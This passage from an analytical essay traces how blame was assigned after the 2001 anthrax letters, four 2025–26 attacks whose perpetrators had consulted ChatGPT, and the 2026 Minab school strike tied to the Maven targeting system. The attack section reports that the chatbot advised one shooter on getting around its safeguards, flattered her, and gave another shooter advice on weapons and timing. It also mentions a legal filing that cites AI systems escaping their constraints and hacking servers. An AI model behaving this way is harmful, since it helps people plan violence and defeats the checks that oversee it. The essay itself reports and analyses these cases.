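The laboratory explanation soon led investigators to suspect the wrong man, Steven Hatfill. He had worked from 1997 to 1999 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), a biodefence laboratory in Maryland. In the first four months of the investigation, eight people gave his name to the FBI. He had boasted of knowing how to weaponise anthrax and had commissioned a report on how an anthrax letter would work. He had also refilled prescriptions for Cipro, an antibiotic that treats anthrax, two days before each mailing. In August 2002, Ashcroft publicly called him a "person of interest".

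These facts had innocent explanations. Hatfill had a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and people in biodefence often wrote scenarios about attacks by post. Once investigators were looking for someone who understood anthrax, ordinary biodefence work counted against Hatfill. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the relevant spores. In June 2008 the government agreed to settle his lawsuit in a deal worth $5.8 million.

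The evidence that cleared Hatfill was mostly genetic. When bacteria grow on a plate, a few colonies may look different from the rest because they carry mutations. Scientists working for the FBI found several such variants in the letters, developed tests for four of them, and searched for them in samples of the Ames strain from laboratories around the world. In 2007, investigators concluded that the spores in the letters came from a flask at USAMRIID labelled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher there, had created and maintained it.

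The rest of the case against Ivins was circumstantial. He had spent unusual hours alone in the laboratory at night before each mailing and could not give a convincing reason. The vaccine programme he had devoted more than twenty years to was failing, and the attacks revived it. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. The letters were posted in a mailbox outside a building used by a student sorority, and Ivins admitted that he had been obsessed with the sorority since college. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, and on 6 August they declared him the sole culprit. The evidence was never tested at trial, and the Justice Department's summary presents only the prosecution's case.

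The FBI had also asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to check its laboratory work, though not its detective work. In its *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), the council agreed that the bacteria were the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered them. It also found no evidence that anyone had added silicon to help the powder disperse, although it could not fully explain the amount of silicon in the powder.

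The committee was less satisfied with the link to the flask. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 being the source but did not prove it, and the link was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not rigorously examined that possibility. Even if the spores descended from the flask, someone must have grown a new batch from it. Prosecutors had argued that very few researchers in the country could have made such pure spores, but the committee saw no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the work required. It thought the work could have taken anything from two or three days to several months.

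Late in its work, the committee learned of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Some of the samples had shown inconsistent traces of Ames DNA, but nobody could grow live anthrax from them. The committee wanted a more thorough review. FBI agents had found no link between al-Qaeda and the letters.

The committee offered no view on whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI replied that a combination of evidence, rather than science alone, had led it to him. That is a reasonable answer, but investigators had used the flask to narrow a very long list of suspects to a few, so doubt about the flask weakens the process of elimination that followed.

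### Who handled what

Public health officials opened the investigation. The FBI took over once the letters made it obvious that this was a crime, and formed a task force with the Postal Inspection Service, the post office's own detectives. The health agencies continued to handle diagnosis and treatment, and a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples by the end of the year. The Postal Service closed two contaminated sorting centres, one for over three years. The Environmental Protection Agency paid for the cleanup of Capitol Hill.

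The agencies seem to have handled the attacks together without much dispute over the cause. The White House's *Press Briefing by Homeland Security Director Tom Ridge, FBI Director Bob Mueller* (2001), held on 2 November, also included officials from the Postal Service and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Only the FBI needed to know who had sent the letters, since doctors would prescribe the same antibiotic whether the spores came from Iraq or Maryland.

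The defence department was in a more awkward position, because its scientists at USAMRIID were examining the powder while their own laboratory was one of its possible sources. In December 2001, Army officials rejected a newspaper report on the spores' genetic make-up, according to Fox News' *Army Rejects Report on Anthrax Origins as Senate Clean-Up Continues*. Whether or not the officials were sincere, the department had an interest in a different explanation.

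The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for legislators, listed 39 hearings on bioterrorism held by 14 congressional committees between May 2001 and May 2002. Most of the titles concern preparedness, medical care or decontamination. One, for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in November 2001, mentions a "domestic bioterrorism threat". Another concerns security at civilian government laboratories, but none mentions security at Army laboratories.

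### Laws that came before the culprit

The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, made it a crime for certain people, including those under indictment and illegal immigrants, to possess listed pathogens. The main law on biological attacks took longer. Senators Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy introduced a bill on 15 November, six days after the FBI published its profile. The House passed its own version by 418 votes to 2 on 12 December, a day after it was introduced. The final Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 0, and Bush signed it on 12 June 2002. It authorised $2.4 billion for the first year, including $509 million for vaccine against smallpox, which had not been used in the attacks.

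By then the White House had been saying for six months that the anthrax was probably American. Yet in *Remarks on Signing the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2002) spoke of terrorist groups, rogue states and "an enemy that hates America", and asked for a Department of Homeland Security.

The act put more emphasis on laboratories than the speech did. Under rules from 1996, a laboratory had to register if it transferred any of 36 dangerous agents. The new act extended registration to laboratories that only kept or used them, created a national database, and required background checks on staff. Such a database would have helped the anthrax investigators. They could not be sure that the CDC's list of anthrax laboratories was complete, so they subpoenaed inventories from more than a hundred facilities and compiled their own list.

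But the checks were designed to find people the law already barred, such as suspected criminals and foreigners without legal status. Ivins, who had spent his career at an Army laboratory, was neither. The health secretary could also exempt government facilities from some of the screening.

Project BioShield followed in July 2004, with about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments that companies had little commercial reason to develop. Hatfill was still under public suspicion, and nobody had yet traced the spores to Ivins's flask.

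| Measure | What the public knew about the culprit | Causal story behind the measure |
|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, October 2001 | Officials suspected foreign terrorists | Criminals and foreigners might obtain pathogens |
| Bioterrorism act, June 2002 | The spores were probably American, the sender unknown | Terrorists will attack again, hospitals are unprepared and laboratories are poorly controlled |
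| Project BioShield, July 2004 | Hatfill was a "person of interest" and nobody faced charges | The country lacks vaccines because no market exists for them |
| Order to review laboratory security, January 2009 | Prosecutors had named Ivins five months earlier | Laboratory staff may themselves be a danger |
| New pathogen rules, October 2012 | The case was closed, with the genetic evidence in dispute | A trusted scientist may become dangerous |

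The last two measures were based on the prosecutors' belief that Ivins was responsible. Bush's 2009 order set up a review of how laboratories secured their pathogens and vetted their staff. After President Barack Obama issued a further order in 2010, the new rules required laboratories that handled the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, to assess employees' suitability before giving them access and to monitor them for signs of trouble afterwards.

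### Did the first explanation fix the policy?

The attacks of 11 September make it hard to establish that the early talk of foreign terrorists determined the response to the letters and that the truth emerged too late to change it. The FDA, the federal regulator of food and drugs, presented the 2002 act as Congress's response to those attacks. Senator John Edwards introduced a bill on biological and chemical weapons on 3 October, the day before officials announced the first anthrax case. Committees had held four hearings on related subjects before 11 September, two of them on the same day in July, and a law passed in 2000 had already set up many of the public health programmes that the 2002 act expanded.

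So Congress might well have passed a similar act even without the letters, though they probably made it faster and more generous. *Responding to Bioterrorism*, a law-review analysis of the act, points out that the contamination of congressional offices made legislators keenly aware of how badly prepared the government was. It treats the attacks mainly as evidence of official neglect, which is an inadvertent cause in Stone's terms. On this account the attacker's identity hardly matters, and most of the act's money went on things that would help against any attacker, such as laboratories, hospital planning and drug stockpiles.

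Public health experts had been asking for such things for years. The act also included other old business, such as the renewal of fees that drug companies pay to regulators, grants for public defibrillators and a provision on digital television channels. This is good evidence for the sceptical view that a disaster mostly helps people who already have a proposal, and it gives little support to the idea that the al-Qaeda theory determined what went into the law.

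The early explanation seems to have affected whom the law treated as dangerous more than it affected general preparations for another attack, which went ahead before the government had identified a culprit. Between 2001 and 2008, the rules on access to pathogens focused on people with a suspicious legal status. The government turned to the mental health and reliability of approved scientists after it had accused one of them of murder. Other worries about laboratories may have contributed to this change, but the timing suggests that attribution affected the rules.

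Even so, the laboratory story did not displace the terrorism story. Congress renewed BioShield's funding in 2013, and no comparable movement arose to shrink the biodefence programme, though there were reasons to at least consider it. If prosecutors were right about Ivins's motive, the national response gave him what he wanted. Funding more anthrax research can also give more people access to anthrax. The new staff rules reduced that risk without requiring anyone to reconsider the spending.

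The word "bioterrorism" made it easy to keep both stories because it describes the weapon and the crime but not the criminal. It fitted al-Qaeda, Iraq and an American vaccine researcher equally well, and it would also fit an attacker who had planned everything with an AI. Prosecutors were themselves preparing to charge Ivins with using a weapon of mass destruction. Unlike COVID-19, whose origin is unresolved, the letters have an official explanation, and it points to a government laboratory. People still usually remember them as a bioterrorist attack.

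## Attacks whose perpetrators had consulted a chatbot

In four attacks between January 2025 and February 2026, police identified a suspect almost at once, whereas the anthrax investigators had spent years looking for one. The public learned later that each suspect had been consulting a chatbot. Accounts of an explosion in Las Vegas and a bombing in Palm Springs, California, focused on the attacker and treated the chatbot as a detail. After shootings at Florida State University (FSU) and in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, the chatbot became the subject of dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and of a criminal investigation.

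### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a decorated soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck blew up. Fortune (2025) reported that in his notes he had called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country. Six days after the explosion, Las Vegas police disclosed that he had used ChatGPT in his planning. He had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain bullets and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

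The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called generative AI a "game-changer" and said he knew of no earlier case in the United States in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device (MPR News, 2025). But a sheriff has no authority over software companies, and McMahill responded by sharing what he knew with other police forces. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's part in the plan was worrying. A search engine could have answered most of the questions that the police described, so ChatGPT probably made little difference.

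Guy Edward Bartkus blew himself up outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs on 17 May 2025, damaging buildings on several blocks. In early June, federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with providing material support to terrorists. The U.S. Department of Justice mentioned in its announcement, without naming a company, that Bartkus had researched powerful explosions on "an AI chat application" three days before Park came to stay with him. The two men then ran "experiments" in a garage where investigators later found large amounts of bomb-making chemicals. The chat records helped prosecutors show when the preparations began.

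The headline of The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) focuses on an alleged accomplice and does not mention AI either. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the same article under a heading that begins "AI Chatbot Allegedly Used to Research Explosive Materials".

### Tumbler Ridge: a company that had noticed

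On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

Ten days later the public learned that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that systems that scan for misuse had detected her account. The company had considered telling the police but decided that her activity did not meet its threshold, according to 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. She had opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

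The first accusation against OpenAI was that it had kept quiet about a dangerous person. People could understand this without an opinion about language models, because the same accusation could be made against a gun shop or a school counsellor. In the spring the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Newsday reported.

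The parents of a critically wounded girl had already sued in March. Victims' families filed seven suits in California in April, and survivors added 30 more at the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the newer complaints make the more damaging claim that OpenAI's investigators judged Van Rootselaar a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. If a court accepts that account, OpenAI's silence will look less like an oversight and more like the calculated risk that Stone described.

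ChatGPT's replies to her became public later, in the autumn, when the magazine Mother Jones published parts of the conversations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises them. According to the magazine, ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards and had called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute". OpenAI tried to keep the logs sealed, but on 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release, except for narrow redactions that included advice about weapons. Corley wrote that a "central issue" was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The lawsuits had started with OpenAI's failure to tell the police, but the chatbot's answers were now just as important.

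OpenAI's account of the conversations became public a few days later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the court filing, the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also said that her use of ChatGPT had fallen by over 90 per cent after she complained about a new version and said she would switch to other AI tools.

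A jury could take the 1,800 refusals as proof that the safeguards usually worked. It could also wonder why nobody at OpenAI asked who she was when ChatGPT had refused her 1,800 times. If she did switch to other tools, that would help OpenAI, because ChatGPT would have contributed less to the final months of planning.

### Florida State: a year's delay

The FSU shooting on 17 April 2025, a month before the Palm Springs bombing, killed two people and wounded five or six others (reports differ). Phoenix Ikner, an FSU student, is awaiting trial for murder.

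Almost a year passed before the public learned that Ikner had used ChatGPT. The local television station WCTV was the first to report on his chat logs, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). WKMG (2026) obtained transcripts from court documents. In one exchange, Ikner complained that everybody saw him as "a bug", and the chatbot tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU.

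Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, described more practical help. He said that Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He opened a criminal investigation on 21 April 2026, saying in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

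But ChatGPT is not a person, and an accomplice normally has to intend to help. The investigation therefore concerns whether OpenAI is criminally responsible for what its chatbot did. OpenAI said the chatbot is "not responsible" for the crime, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting. OpenAI says bot "not responsible"* (2026).

In May, Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, the claim that OpenAI gave a dangerous thing to someone it should have known might misuse it (News4JAX, 2026). She also sued Ikner, the gunman, for battery, so suing the company did not require her to play down what he had done.

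### How a lawsuit gets from the gunman to the company

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the harm. Proving causation usually means showing that the harm would not have happened without the failure. The connection must also be close enough for the law to hold the company responsible, which lawyers call *proximate cause*. Another person's deliberate crime often breaks that connection, much as participants in the bank experiments gave priority to a deliberate human act. The main exception is a crime that the company should have foreseen.

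That exception explains why the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely so heavily on the ban of June 2025. The ban shows that OpenAI had seen some danger, although banning a user for violent talk is not the same as predicting a massacre. Joshi has no such ban to cite. Her lawyers argue instead that ChatGPT's failure to recognize the danger was itself a defect. In the complaint, quoted by Orlando Weekly, they say that Ikner's conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was about to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or never had the ability to.

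OpenAI has answered at almost every step:

| Claim | What the plaintiffs argue | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to tell the police | The company knew enough about the user to report her | No law required a report, and a chatbot company does not have a therapist's duty to warn |
| Negligence towards the victims | The danger was obvious from the conversations | It could not have known what Ikner planned |
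| Defective design | ChatGPT flatters users and misses signs of violence | ChatGPT is not a product, so it cannot be a defective one |
| Help with the attack | The chatbot gave advice on weapons and timing | It gave factual information, and the user committed the crime |

The therapist comparison refers to a duty that California's Supreme Court recognised in 1976, after a patient told his psychologist he would kill a woman and then did so. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* and *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* report OpenAI's denials in the FSU cases. The company has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Joshi replied that the amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

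The argument that ChatGPT is not a product matters because American law can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if the maker was careful. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech or as a service, plaintiffs have to prove carelessness, and the user's own choice becomes a stronger defence.

Even if a crime was foreseeable, plaintiffs must also prove that the defendant's conduct made a difference to the outcome. The Tumbler Ridge families must show that a call to the RCMP in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting eight months later. That depends on what the officers would have done and whether Van Rootselaar would still have obtained guns. In the FSU case, the question is whether Ikner would have carried out the attack, or killed as many people, without the chatbot's advice.

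### Choosing the courtroom

In September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the motion as saying that the case involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". This is a reasonable argument about venue, since the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. The motion also lists other causes, each at least partly the responsibility of a Canadian government.

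Three days later the province itself sued OpenAI in California, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reported. The province runs schools and health services, so a trial about mental health treatment could have put its own conduct in question. By suing, it joined the accusers. The accusation may still be right, and the province may not have sued to avoid blame. It also opposed sealing the chat logs. But each party was asking for a trial where its own conduct would be less prominent. The victims also have a financial reason to prefer California, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

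In 2026, Corley's order opened the logs without deciding whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge in Florida had returned the state's own case against OpenAI to a state court. That ruling did not settle causation either, but the release of the logs will make the argument about it much better informed.

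### Suing over the sales pitch

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, the first American state to do so, and named Altman personally as a defendant. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page for parents. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

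A claim for deceptive trade practices avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation. The state can argue that OpenAI told the public its product was safe while knowing otherwise, and cite the FSU shooting as an example of the danger, without proving that ChatGPT caused it. The complaint does the same with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

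Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks, including mass shootings. These suits also rest mainly on consumer protection law. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) traces the approach to New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, which has cost the company $942 million in penalties and other relief.

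OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, and that no system can be perfect. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that the company's spokesman mentioned parental controls and reminders to take breaks. The company also asked for industry-wide rules. This sensibly answers a charge of misleading parents, but it has little to do with a 20-year-old asking about ammunition.

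Once an attack is an example in a broader case, the remedies sought can have little to do with the attack. Some of the eight states' demands would stop OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. In September, Florida asked its court for immediate restrictions on ChatGPT, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Neither self-improving models nor escaped agents played any part in the shooting at FSU. As a sceptic about causal stories would expect, people who already wanted limits on AI had found a court case in which to seek them.

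### Columbine in the news and in Congress

People argued about the causes of school shootings long before chatbots existed. In April 1999, two students murdered twelve fellow students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. In *Guns, Hollywood, and School Safety*, Lawrence and Birkland (2004) examined how the news media and Congress defined the problem afterwards, using content analysis (sorting texts into categories and counting them) of news coverage and legislative activity.

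Journalists and legislators both concentrated on gun control. They differed substantially on the other explanations, including what kind of problem the shooting represented and what to do about it. Lawrence and Birkland attribute this to the institutions' different structures and incentives. Attention in one can increase attention in the other, but it doesn't have to. Lawrence and Birkland also found that prominent politicians widened the gap by encouraging reporters to follow story lines that had little to do with the bills Congress was working on.

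In Florida, similarly, the attorney general's remark about murder charges encouraged reporters to treat ChatGPT as an accomplice, but the civil complaint filed six weeks later was largely about marketing. A newspaper reader and a Highlands County judge would therefore understand the problem differently. However, an attorney general can bring a legal case based on such a story without waiting for a legislative majority, unlike a senator who complains about violent films.

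In 2026, politicians on both the left and the right found it useful to blame the chatbot. Florida's attorney general is a Republican, as are seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October, while British Columbia has a left-wing government. Blaming the chatbot may still become a party position.

### What separates the two groups

Chat records existed in all four cases, so records alone cannot explain the difference. A prior flag may explain it better, but OpenAI is known to have flagged only Van Rootselaar. The flag seems to have led to faster coverage, since the press reported on her account within ten days but took a year to report on Ikner's chats.

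| Attack | Delay before the chats became public | Main source of the disclosure | Deaths besides the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 6 days | Police | 0 |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | 18 days | Federal prosecutors | 0 |
| FSU, April 2025 | About a year | Local television and court documents | 2 |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | 10 days | The press and OpenAI | 8 |

The groups differ more clearly in their victims. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs only the attackers died. The FSU and Tumbler Ridge attacks left grieving families, who attract sympathy and also have *standing*, the right to sue over a harm they have suffered that a court can remedy. Owners of damaged buildings in Palm Springs would have had standing too, but property damage is a much weaker basis for a lawyer's case than the death of a child. A family's suit also produces news for months, with each complaint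 and each unsealed document.

The date of disclosure could explain the difference in attention just as well, however. The public learned of the first two attackers' chats in the first half of 2025 and of the others' in 2026, after Raine's death had made ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users a familiar complaint. The FSU shooting best supports this explanation, because it happened before the Palm Springs attack and still became an AI story. If its logs had surfaced in the week of the shooting, they might have received the same brief attention as Livelsberger's. Four cases are too few to tell whether the victims or the timing mattered more, and the conversations also differed in substance. Ikner allegedly received advice on carrying out a shooting, whereas Livelsberger asked about the law on fireworks.

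The institutions involved also had different powers. The Las Vegas police and the prosecutors in the Palm Springs case had good reason to treat the chats as evidence of planning, but they had no authority to regulate the product. Families and state attorneys general could bring civil suits, even though the death tolls were far below the thresholds in laws on catastrophic AI risk.

People still call the FSU and Tumbler Ridge attacks mass shootings, even in headlines about the lawsuits, with "ChatGPT-linked" added at most as an adjective. AI became a second issue in a familiar kind of crime, and that issue depended on having a company to sue and logs for a judge to unseal. An attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private computer would leave no account to ban, no company records, and perhaps no defendant worth suing.

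## The Minab school strike of 2026: outdated intelligence, a targeting system or commanders

Parents in the Iranian town of Minab, where American missiles hit a primary school on 28 February 2026, have much less recourse than the families in Florida and Tumbler Ridge, who could sue a company. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) points out that military contractors do not bear the cost of defects in their products, and that neither American nor international law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm in war. Without lawsuits to force the release of documents, the public has had to rely on satellite images, human rights investigators and anonymous officials. There is now little doubt that the missiles were American, but people still disagree about whether to blame an old database, an AI-enabled targeting system or the commanders who approved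 the target.

### The strike and the dead

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran at 9.45 that morning, according to US officials cited by Amnesty International (2026). Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school called parents to fetch their children, but many had half an hour or less to get there. One teacher was standing in the yard with her preschool class when the first missile hit the school steps. She said the second came less than a minute later.

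The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

Death counts differ, partly because many victims could be identified only by DNA. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has compiled the most careful public list and found a name for everyone in its minimum count.

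| Who counted | When | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab | Day of the strike | 51 | 51 pupils |
| Iranian state media | March | 168 | Most of them |
| Prosecutor of Minab | April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | October | At least 157 | 123 |

The Iranian prosecutor's figure includes a six-month-old foetus and replaced the earlier figure of 168. News agencies were still using 168 five months later, in September, and some American articles from the spring give 175.

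### Four causes and the evidence for them

An officer from outside US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, led the Pentagon's internal investigation. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April. The Pentagon has not published it, so most public knowledge of its contents comes from a September Bloomberg report based on interviews with people involved.

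They described a series of failures that began with bad records. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarises the report, American databases still listed the school's site as an IRGC facility, although satellite images had shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings there for years. Some analysts noticed, but nobody entered the change in the main database the military used for targeting.

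Most of the people who might have caught the mistake were already gone. The Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths and hired about 166 people to carry it out, Crootof writes. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Bloomberg's sources said no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

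Bloomberg's sources also blamed excessive trust among some Central Command staff in target recommendations from the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend weapons. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that language models such as Anthropic's Claude feed into Maven by scanning and summarising documents. The sources said that Maven had put the school's site on its list of recommended targets for the first day. Target lists that used to take hours of work took minutes.

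A fourth cause comes from separate reporting by CNN, which Cohen recounts in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

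| Possible cause | What is on the public record | What rests on unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Images show the wall between school and base | The targeting database still called the site military |
| Cuts to civilian protection | The Pentagon eliminated the posts | No specialist looked at this site |
| Reliance on Maven | Officials said the military used Maven to choose targets in Iran | Maven recommended this site and staff trusted it too much |
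| Commanders' haste | The military struck a very large number of targets on the first day | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence |

The right-hand column contains nearly everything that would connect a general failing to this school. The sources may be accurate, but they took part in the events or the inquiry and could have their own interests.

Even if they are right about Maven, it is hard to estimate how much difference the software made. The record was wrong before Maven used it, and the American military has made similar mistakes without such software. Crootof describes two strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a group of civilians in 2021, in which operators took ambiguous signs as confirmation that they had the right target. According to Albergotti's sources, the Minab base would probably have been on a list of targets that Central Command had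 built up over decades.

Speed may have mattered more than the recommendation. The school was closing because the war had started, so a strike the next day would probably have hit an empty building. Maven seems to have made the deaths more likely by doing a good deal to help the military reach so many targets on the first morning, although commanders chose the pace.

### From "Iran did it" to "a human decided"

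President Donald Trump first tried to blame Iran, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The claim was weak from the start. On 4 March the Pentagon showed reporters a map of its strikes with a mark at Minab's location. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that an analyst identified the missile in a video as a type of Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has.

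Two other explanations were public by then. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) appeared on 3 March. A day later, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested that the military had relied on outdated information when attacking the neighbouring base. Human Rights Watch (2026) ruled out a stray missile and asked whether those responsible should have known that the building was a school. By 12 March the US had opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

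Anyone who could buy satellite pictures could therefore have reached the outdated-intelligence explanation within five days, whereas the FBI took several years to trace the anthrax letters to a flask.

People began to suspect AI at the same time, for reasons that had little to do with evidence from Minab. The Pentagon and Anthropic had just quarrelled in public over the military use of Claude, which Anthropic considered too unreliable for autonomous weapons. American forces had also reportedly used Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran.

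Albergotti disputed this suspicion in an article of 18 March. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that human analysts had missed the school or failed to add it to the database. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make an error that an internet search could have prevented, and concluded that the "initial speculation turned out to be wrong". His sources agree with Bloomberg's about the records. His conclusion about AI now looks premature, because a system can pass on a human mistake and leave people less time to notice it.

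Some of the evidence against Maven was also irrelevant to the strike. Air Force Times quoted Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That accuracy is alarming when Maven is used to identify objects such as lorries, but the reported problem at Minab was a wrong label in a database.

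The US government said very little for months, although an official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. The first two stages of a standard damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that the US was responsible. The military did not order the third stage, a full review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One official told CNN that the formal investigation had replaced it, but other sources saw the decision as damage control. A year earlier, the agency's review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump, and the agency's director had lost his job.

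In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers had made a new demand for the findings. Trump told Fox News that week, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". This brought AI into the argument in a second way, as a reason to doubt that the US had fired at all.

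The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report on 17 September. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school building had been the intended point of impact. This is consistent with the old-database explanation, because someone can aim precisely at a building and be wrong about what it is. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, as a source of "unserious nonsense". The mission had no power to compel American witnesses, and its report is not legally binding.

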